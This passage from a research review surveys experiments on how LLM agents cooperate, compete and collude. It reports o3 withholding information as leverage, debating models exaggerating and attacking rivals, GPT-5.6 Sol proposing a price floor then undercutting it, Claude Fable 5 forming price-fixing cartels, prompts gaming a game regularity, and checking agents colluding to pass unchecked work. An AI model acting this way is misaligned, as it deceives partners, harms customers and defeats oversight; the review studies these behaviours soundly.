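| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
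| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and general ability, as rated by users of the website Chatbot Arena, was 0.16. With so few models, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

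Most of the differences persisted in larger groups. With 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% of the new ceiling and o3 reached 18%. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, falling to 20%.

### Unwilling or overloaded

The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini reached over 90% of the ceiling when software sent information for them and under 20% when software requested it for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information from one another.

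The evidence is fairly good for o3. Agents had to write their strategy in a "private thoughts" field on every turn, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This kind of search could count entries that mention bargaining only to reject it, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

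The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is much weaker. It answered 94.6% of requests at baseline. When software made the requests, o3-mini's output fell by two-thirds, even though helping was still free and the instruction was the same. If the only problem had been unwillingness to send what was requested, more complete requests should not have reduced output.

When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them but submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4%. An agent that fails to submit a finished task loses $10,000 of its own revenue, so selfishness can't explain the drop in submissions. The automated requests may have given it too much to handle. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, although much of that increase reflects the fall in completed tasks. Multiplying average messages per completed task by the average number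 of completed tasks suggests that total messages rose from about 450 to about 820.

GPT-5-mini shows a similar pattern. When software made the requests, it answered 65.0% of them, up from 45.4%, but completed only half as many tasks. Automating the sending removes a chore as well as any opportunity to refuse, so even o3's results may partly reflect workload. It submitted only 44.6% of its finished tasks at baseline, but all of them when software did the sending.

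The private thoughts also count against the idea that o3-mini was unwilling. Only 0.1% of its entries contained the phrases about withholding or bargaining that were so common in o3's, yet o3-mini did very badly in those runs, averaging just 27 tasks.

The share of requests answered is a doubtful measure of willingness, because an agent may ask three others for the same piece and need only one of them to send it. In one later test, DeepSeek-R1 completed 82% of the ceiling while answering only 57% of requests. An appendix also gives o3-mini's baseline figure as 70.5% instead of 94.6%, apparently for the same runs.

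The prompt may explain why o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about trades and leverage, which surprised Yadav and colleagues because they see no financial framing in the environment. It set the work in a company, listed every agent's revenue beside its name, and warned that agents could alter information. An employee shown such a list might well assume that the firm was comparing them with their colleagues. Deutsch expected people to act on the interdependence they perceive, and these models may have treated one another as rivals even though neither the instruction nor the payoffs made them so. Earlier messages and private thoughts also stayed in each agent's context, so a few early attempts to trade could have led to more.

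### Three remedies

The researchers tried three changes to the original experiment:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- A bonus paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece it shared.
- Limited visibility hid the other agents' revenue, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier private thoughts.

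The table shows the change in tasks completed.

| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
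| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still only half the ceiling. This fits the view that o3 had been reluctant to share. But the bonus, like the protocol, also signals that the company wants agents to share, so o3's response doesn't prove that it had been pursuing its own revenue.

The bonus was the least effective remedy for o3-mini, which is further evidence that unwillingness was not its main problem. GPT-5-mini improved more with the protocol than with the bonus, even though the protocol did not change any payoffs. A designer might therefore try a clearer instruction before changing the rewards.

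Limited visibility helped most of the models, which fits the idea that the list of revenues suggested a contest. But the researchers removed several things at once, so the list may not have been the cause. Claude Sonnet 4's loss of 15% could be chance, since its average of 112 tasks had a margin of error of 22. GPT-4.1-mini's large percentage gain was an increase from 12 tasks to 25.

The bonus pays an agent for helping, whether or not the recipient succeeds. A full team reward would give each of the ten agents $1,000 whenever any of them completed a $10,000 task. An agent that sent a piece of information would get the same $1,000 as under the bonus, but only if the recipient finished the task. By Deutsch's definition, only the team reward links the sender's and recipient's goals. Under the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more unsolicited information and its response rate rose to 126.2%, but the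 group completed almost no more tasks than without it.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) proposes a reward for sharing that falls between these two. The reward depends on how much an agent's information raises the probability that its teammates assign to the correct answer. If a fact raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, the agent that shared it receives two bits of reward, one for each doubling. An agent receives no reward for sending useless information.

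Rewarding only the result can lead agents to stop helping each other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) used a game in which each agent chooses among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by paying for a query, and it can then post a warning. An automatic method rewrote the prompt for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to improve the game's score. The team's success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. The new prompts exploited the fact that the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one.

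Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the regularity and to zero when he reversed it. Prompts that he optimised to reward queries for the difference they made kept Muse Spark's success at 100% in all three versions.

### Selfish instructions and no instructions

Yadav and colleagues varied the payoff and the wording but always asked for cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead told models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

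The five newer models nearly always defected when they played each game only once. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

The researchers then let the models change the game by agreeing on a contract. Each model proposed payments that would depend on what the models did in the game, and the models voted on the proposals. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, a model earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other model does.

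Contracts raised the average payoff across the four games to 0.80. Letting a mediator play on behalf of models that delegated to it raised the average to 0.70, and repeating the game with the same partner raised it to 0.59. When the models changed partners each round but could see each other's past behaviour, the averages were only 0.23 and 0.32 in the two versions tested.

These results support two of the assumptions needed to apply Deutsch's theory to agents. The models mostly acted on the goal in the instruction, and their behaviour changed when the link between their payoffs changed. Self-interest was among the stated reasons for most of their decisions, including decisions to cooperate. Selfish instructions therefore don't have to produce poor group results if the agents can make binding agreements. Yadav and colleagues' agents could propose trades but could not enforce them.

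Models differ more when the prompt doesn't state a goal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a fund, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally. If all seven used the same fund, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Each round, agents chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

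Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or less 69% of the time, and sometimes explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also found that reasoning models cooperated less, and that groups with more of them earned less.

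Reasoning itself doesn't necessarily make models selfish. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest, although the last figure comes from a single run. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected consistently with or without reasoning.

Model size doesn't predict contributions well either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that final-round contributions in one family of models fell from 100% to 0% as size increased from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, another family from the same laboratory, they rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion.

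The developer seems to matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell across successive small OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An organisation that upgrades its agents may therefore get quite different levels of cooperation from the same prompt.

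Affonso's cooperation rates are not strictly comparable across all the models, because the smaller ones played one another as well as fixed strategies, while most of the larger ones played only fixed strategies. The choice of opponent strongly affects the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. It has much less effect on the rate for GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated with any opponent.

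### When helping has a price

The models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment all date from 2025. Malenfant tested several from 2026, using a simplified version of his warning game in which software played the other agent. A model could earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or give that up and pay a cost k to find the information that its partner needed. Helping brought the team a reward of 1, of which the model received a share α. It therefore gained by helping only if

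α > 0.35 + k

Helping always raised the total reward, but the prompt asked the model to maximise its own payoff. The table shows how often each model helped, based on 3,015 decisions per model across different values of α and k.

| Model | When helping lowered its own payoff | When helping made no difference to it | When helping raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
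| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

The five models behaved differently because they acted on different goals. Misunderstanding the payoffs does not explain the difference, since each model answered at least 99.7% of questions about them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the instruction to maximise their own payoff. Claude Fable 5 typically acknowledged that helping would reduce its own payoff, then helped anyway because its partner would otherwise make an unsafe choice. The game's references to safety may have encouraged this, and a model might be less generous if its partner were missing a sales figure instead.

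The middle column is closest to Yadav and colleagues' experiment, because helping neither raises nor lowers the helper's payoff. Even among newer models, rates of helping in this case range from 2.7% to 100%. When an agent's reward is the same whether or not it helps, the designer is relying on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

Those habits may not carry over even to a similar task. In the full game, where copies of the same model had to make queries and send and use warnings, Claude Fable 5 made queries at 26.7% of opportunities and its teams never succeeded. Just over half of its responses were not in the required format, which explains some of the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never helped at its own expense, succeeded every time. With the standard payoffs, each agent gained by making a query if its partner did the same, so a model that pursued its own payoff had good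 reason to cooperate.

Group size mattered too. Claude Opus 4.8 made queries at 90% of opportunities in pairs but at only 14.7% in groups of ten. It may have had the same goal in both cases, because the team succeeded only if every agent chose correctly, and one agent's help was more likely to be wasted in a larger group. Even so, a designer who had tested this model only in pairs would have expected far more cooperation from ten agents than they produced.

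## Language-model teams under collaboration, conformity and competition

A designer can change how a team works without changing its payoffs or stated goal, by changing who leads, who sees what and whose suggestions count. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, tested rules of this kind on teams of language models. They cite Deutsch's 1949 theory and vary what they call the "structure of interdependence". They use their framework, AGORA, to compare collaboration, conformity and competition with a team that has no such structure.

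### How a team revises itself

Each team has a chairman and several specialists, such as an agent that searches the web. The chairman receives the task, decides which specialists to start, and submits one answer for the whole team. The models' networks stay fixed, but the team repeatedly rewrites the instructions and roles it works with:

1. The team attempts a batch of tasks, usually 17 or 20.
2. A learning method updates each agent's instructions, skills or memories.
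3. The agents write notes on their teammates' strengths and weaknesses.
4. They propose changes to the team, such as adding a role or rewriting its common rules.
5. The old and new versions of the team solve the same 20 problems, and the software undoes the changes if the new version does clearly worse.

The structure of interdependence directly affects only the notes, the proposals and the choice of chairman.

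| Structure | Notes on teammates | Who proposes changes | Who decides | Chairman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No notes | Everyone | Nobody; all proposals go forward | Fixed |
| Collaboration | Agents share freely and review each other's notes | Everyone | The team; a proposal fails if more reviews oppose it than support it | Fixed |
| Conformity | Agents make contact only when stuck, and defer to each other's self-assessments | Chairman | Chairman | Fixed |
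| Competition | Agents share as little as possible and see how their scores compare | Chairman | Chairman, after reading reviews | Top scorer |

The instructions for competition tell each agent that it is judged on its own track record, not how much it helps, and that it should "treat every interaction as a cost, not an investment in the team." After each batch, the agent with the highest score becomes chairman, unless there is a tie.

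Hwang and colleagues used three benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require web searches), LoCoBench (programming tasks in large codebases) and OfficeQA Pro (calculations from long Treasury documents). They also used three learning methods. In Meta-Team, agents edit their own instructions. SkillOpt rewrites a skill document after studying graded attempts. MemRL stores past attempts and tracks how useful they have been.

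Each team used a weaker Qwen model for every role, a stronger one for every role, or the stronger one for only the most important specialist role and the weaker one for the rest. This gives 27 combinations of benchmark, method and team, each tested under all four structures.

### Large effects in both directions

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in five of the 27 settings. The last row is the average across all 27.

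| Setting | Before | None | Collaboration | Conformity | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, mixed team, SkillOpt | 48.3 | 51.7 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| GAIA, strong team, SkillOpt | 45.0 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| LoCoBench, weak team, Meta-Team | 52.9 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 22.6 |
| LoCoBench, strong team, SkillOpt | 63.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 83.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro, mixed team, SkillOpt | 17.2 | 21.5 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
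| Average of all 27 settings | 40.4 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.7 |

A mixed team under competition achieved the best result on GAIA, 74.2%. The strong model scored 49.2% when it went through the same learning process alone. But competition more than halved the weak team's score on LoCoBench. Compared with no structure, competition produced both the largest gain in the 27 settings (22.5 points) and the largest loss (20.8 points).

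The averages are much closer together. Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the best of the three structures outperformed the condition with no structure in 24 of the 27 settings, but picking the best of three favours the structures. If all four conditions were equivalent, the best of the three would still win in about 20 settings, and it would win in 24 or more about 7% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in only seven settings, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that even those tests are optimistic because they chose the best structure after seeing the results.

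The researchers also ran the learning process only once in each condition. They tested each finished team three times, which shows how much its score varies but not whether a second team would have developed in the same way. With other models, competition did not help the mixed team. Under competition, it scored 32.5% on GAIA with Google's Gemma models, compared with 37.5% with no structure, and 61.6% on LoCoBench with Mistral models, compared with 83.5%. The weak team's collapse on LoCoBench did recur with Mistral models, where it scored 45.5% under competition and 71.4% with no structure.

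### Who became chairman

Hwang and colleagues attribute the good results to a change of leadership. In the mixed GAIA team, a weak chairman initially passed work to the strong web agent, and the team made about twice as many model calls per task as the strong model alone. Under competition with SkillOpt, the web agent became chairman after the first batch. In the final test it started few of the other agents, so an average of 1.38 agents worked on each task.

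This resembles substitutability, since one agent's work took the place of everyone else's. It isn't social loafing, because the other agents didn't choose to do less; the new chairman didn't call on them.

Removing a weak chairman can account for only part of the improvement, because before any learning the strong model alone scored 51.7%, only about three points more than the mixed team. The rest must come from what the web agent learned, or from luck. SkillOpt accepted two of the web agent's four new skill documents, but none of the four it wrote for the strong model working alone. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the web agent learned from its teammates, which is plausible but hard to establish from one run of each kind.

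Luck influenced who became chairman. Under SkillOpt and Meta-Team, an agent's score is the team's success rate on the tasks that agent took part in. With Meta-Team on GAIA, the mixed team solved 11 of its 17 tasks. The web agent had not taken part in one of the failed tasks, so it scored 11 out of 16, which made it chairman. On LoCoBench, the weak team solved 10 of 20 tasks. A file-reading agent had also been absent from one failed task, so it became chairman with 10 out of 19, and that team ended at 22.6%. In two strong GAIA teams, the new chairman had taken part in a single successful task.

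In mixed teams, the chairman changed seven times. Two changes put a strong agent in charge, and the other five, all on OfficeQA Pro, put a weak one in charge. Hwang and colleagues blame the weak chairmen for the poor results on OfficeQA Pro, but with SkillOpt, collaboration and conformity also did worse than no structure even though they kept the original chairman.

A follow-up on GAIA, with a much weaker model in the weak roles, gives better evidence that leadership matters. The mixed team scored 3.3% before learning, largely because its chairman often failed to submit an answer. Under competition with MemRL, the strong web agent eventually became chairman. The team then reached 65.8%, with the web agent solving nearly every test session alone. A designer who already knows which model is stronger could put it in charge from the start, without a contest.

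The test conditions may also explain some of the advantage of working alone. Sessions had a 15-minute limit and shared the same processors, so a team with more active agents could fail because it ran more slowly.

### Competition without opposed rewards

These results provide little evidence about what happens when agents' goals conflict, because the competition was mostly in the wording. Under every structure, success depended on the team's single answer. MemRL gave all the memories that agents had used +1 when the team succeeded and −1 when it failed, which is a team reward. Under Meta-Team, two agents that took part in the same tasks would also receive the same competitive score. Only one agent could be chairman, but the chairman received no reward for it.

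Information, permissions and leadership did change, and these belong mainly to means interdependence. The label "none" is also misleading in Deutsch's terms, because the agents it describes still worked together on one answer. Conformity matches none of his three kinds of link.

Agents might still have behaved like rivals because the instructions described them as rivals. Deutsch expected competitors to communicate less, but in the final tests the weak teams sent 1.5 to 2.1 times as many messages under competition as under collaboration, depending on the benchmark. The mixed GAIA team sent fewer under competition, but its chairman was often working alone. These counts are weak evidence against Deutsch's prediction because they don't show whether the agents were helping, arguing or confused.

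The displayed scores may have affected the results. Seeing the other agents' revenue may have had an effect in Yadav and colleagues' experiment too, where a change that included hiding it helped most models. AGORA combines displayed scores with minimal sharing and a changing chairman, so it can't separate their effects. A more direct test of Deutsch's theory would keep the chairman and the sharing rules fixed and change only whether an agent gains or loses when a teammate succeeds.

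### A debate with one winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by changing the goal in the instructions. Four leading models of the time debated a task over several rounds. In one version, the prompt called the debate a zero-sum game with one winner and said that the loser would be removed from the platform. It still told the models that their first priority was to complete the task.

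A language model rated each response for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work and attacks on others. The table shows the combined score, where higher means more competitive, and the quality of the answers. Quality means accuracy for the fact-finding task and factuality for the other two, both from 0 to 1.

| Task | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, zero-sum | Competitive behaviour, ordinary | Competitive behaviour, zero-sum |
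|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The models mostly exaggerated the value of their own proposals, but they also used more inflammatory language and attacked one another more. This fits Deutsch's account of competition well. The smaller effect on fact-finding fits too, because he suggested that blocking a rival is harder to excuse when everyone can check the answer.

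However, the prompt combines rivalry with a threat. Models might also exaggerate if told that the whole group would be removed for a bad answer. Ma and colleagues did not test that version, so the effect may not come entirely from opposed goals.

Adding a judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced competitive behaviour in all three tasks. It also raised factuality in the two writing tasks, to 0.21 and 0.36, but lowered accuracy in the fact-finding task to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses needed to find a difficult answer. A judge that favoured particular agents made the models more sycophantic.

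### Rivalry between groups

Competition between groups might increase cooperation within them, which Deutsch's experiment could not rule out. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* by having six copies of a small model play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gave the moves neutral names.

In one condition, every agent played every other and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, agents in two teams of three played only members of the other team and tried to get the highest group score. In a combined condition, agents played both teammates and rivals and were told to pursue both scores. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

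| Model | Individual goal | Group goal, rivals only | Both goals, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most, mainly with their own teammates, in the condition that combined repeated play with rivalry between groups. Tonini and Galke attribute this to the combination. Cogito did not follow the pattern and also gave the least accurate answers to questions about the game.

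The group goal could explain the increase without any rivalry. With these payoffs, cooperating is always the better choice for teammates who care only about their combined score, just as it is for players under a full team reward, whether or not another team exists. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the experiment would need a condition with a group goal and no opposing group.

The mix of opponents also changed, since 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between teammates, compared with none in the condition with only rivals. Agents in the combined condition also cooperated more on the first move of a match, before they knew who their opponent was, but they knew they might be facing a teammate.

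Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, many of them much newer. Chen put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made further decisions in which it could also keep some of the points.

A group's name had little effect once giving points away meant a loss for the giver. Among the models that had strongly favoured their own group when giving involved no loss, the typical gap in its favour fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2. Earlier rounds of play had a larger effect, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

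Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly disappeared when agents saw a history in which everyone divided points equally, and it reversed when they saw one in which their own group favoured the other. This is close to Deutsch's "crude law", in that behaviour that would normally follow from a negative link can also spread because agents have seen it before. The favouritism occurred without any shared group goal or prize for beating the other group.

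Attacks by another group had no general effect, across the 15 models, on how much agents favoured their own group. After five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed them, GPT-4o agents favoured their own group by 2.4 points more than before, while GPT-5.1 agents favoured it by 2.0 points less. These results are a reason for caution about using a rival group to produce cooperation.

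Some recent models appeared impartial in ordinary play. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. But when the invented history showed each group favouring itself, GPT-6 Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group 0.8 more. A group of identical agents may therefore behave fairly because they all started that way, and testing such a group won't show how its members would behave after joining agents that already favour their own group.

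## Competing sellers that collude or deceive

Sometimes a designer wants agents to be rivals, as when the owner of an online marketplace wants sellers to compete so that prices fall. Rewarding each seller only for its own profit does not make them pure rivals, because they can all gain from high prices. Both learning programs and language models acting as sellers have kept prices high at their customers' expense.

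### Two sellers and two prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pricing programs with the demand formula used in the table below. Two sellers offer similar products to 100 potential customers, who can also buy nothing. Each unit costs a seller 1. If each seller cares only about its profit in the current round, both end up charging about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

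| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| A charges 1.47, B charges 1.92 | 36.6 | 11.8 | 59.3 |
| A charges 1.92, B charges 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.6 | 59.3 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 71.8 |

The last column is the value that customers get beyond what they pay.

If both sellers charge 1.92 and only A cuts its price, A gains and B loses, so the link between them is negative for this change. If both cut their prices, both lose, so the link is positive for that change. If all four combinations of keeping and cutting prices are equally likely, the correlation between the sellers' profits is −0.58. This correlation suggests rivalry but doesn't show what the sellers could gain together. Like any such correlation, it also changes with their behaviour.

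This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging more. When both sellers move from the low price to the high one, they gain 23 between them and their customers lose 39.

Undercutting is profitable in a single round but can be unprofitable when rounds repeat. A seller that undercuts gains about 3 in that round, but loses about 12 if both sellers then charge the low price for just one round. Even the most profitable cut, to a price of about 1.66, gains only about 7. The threat of a short price war can keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion.

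### Learning programs that punished price cuts

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a simple program that learned by trial and error. The program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They couldn't send messages and had no information about demand, and each received only its own profit as a reward.

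The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). In the main experiment, pairs of sellers averaged 85%. Other learning settings gave between 70% and 90%. Groups of three reached 64% and groups of four 56%. In early experiments with people, two sellers often colluded and four almost never did, though later results were less clear.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had settled on 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3–4%. Deutsch expected rivals to obstruct each other in this way, but here the obstruction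 kept prices high, which benefited both programs.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may charge too much. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future can't enforce an agreement, but in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak that Calvano and colleagues discuss, they held back output even more than programs that could punish each other.

Calvano's team therefore made their own programs give less weight to future rewards. When a reward in the next round counted for only 35% as much as one in the current round, the profit measure fell to 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 12 points of that 16%. Programs without memory also made only small extra profits. After small forced price cuts, both programs briefly went even lower, which looks more like punishment than like prices drifting back to their usual level.

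This experiment is strong evidence that the programs acted strategically, though not perfectly. Each program's behaviour was the best response to the other's in only about half the sessions, but the mistakes reduced their profits very little. The result may depend on how a program learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that giving similar programs the information that lower prices increase sales could substantially change the outcome.

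The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and what they learned was mostly specific to the rival they trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Language models setting prices

A language model can set prices without this long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 each ran one seller for 300 rounds, with the same demand formula. Each saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for itself between rounds. The models couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that the rival was a program.

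The researchers compared two instructions, running each 21 times. In both, they told the model to make long-run profit its top priority. In the first, they also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to try aggressive options and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than a competitor.

Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, even though the instruction didn't mention competitors. With the second, the average profit was 28.6, or 55% on Calvano and colleagues' scale. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, which made lower profits than the earlier model, averaging 27.2, or 43%. Its average price was 1.79, still well above 1.47.

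The models' notes suggest that avoiding price wars was one reason. Of 88,419 sentences about their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both changes.

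Fear of a price war is probably not the whole explanation. Price wars rarely came up in the models' output, and the models punished price cuts only mildly. Under the first instruction, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, a model cut its own by an average of only about 0.01 in the next round. That is far too little to deter a seller that could gain 7 by undercutting, although the average may understate the response to a large, sudden cut.

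Telling the language models that profit now is better than profit later also made almost no difference to the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. By contrast, impatience had greatly reduced collusion among the learning programs. The language models may have kept prices high partly because they generally tend to avoid cutting them.

High prices benefited some sellers more than others. When one model had the first instruction and its rival had the second, the rival charged less and earned more. A firm that wants to beat a particular competitor therefore has some reason to choose the second, more aggressive instruction.

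Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models chose how much of several products to supply and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly.

### Vending machines at one location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, lets the models in its simulations communicate, so they can make explicit deals. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and, according to TechFeed, can email one another, trade and send money. In a July 2026 round, they also knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

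In that round, all three models were paying $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it the lowest price at the location. Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

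Models differ in how readily they collude. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

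A model that refuses to collude doesn't necessarily object to collusion. In one case described in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model turned down a deal because it was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons instead.

The next generation of models did not collude in the four Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The three models also ran vending machines alone.

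| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The models earned between 12% and 27% less when competing than when selling alone, so they could have gained from a cartel, but they did not form one. A designer who knows only that each model's goal is to make money therefore can't tell whether it will compete or collude.

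### Collusion after the reward stops

Collusion may continue after the reward for it is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of language models that were supposed to check each other's work. The rule for checking was impossible to satisfy, and the reward favoured accepting the work anyway. Once a pair had begun accepting unchecked work, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair under different conditions.

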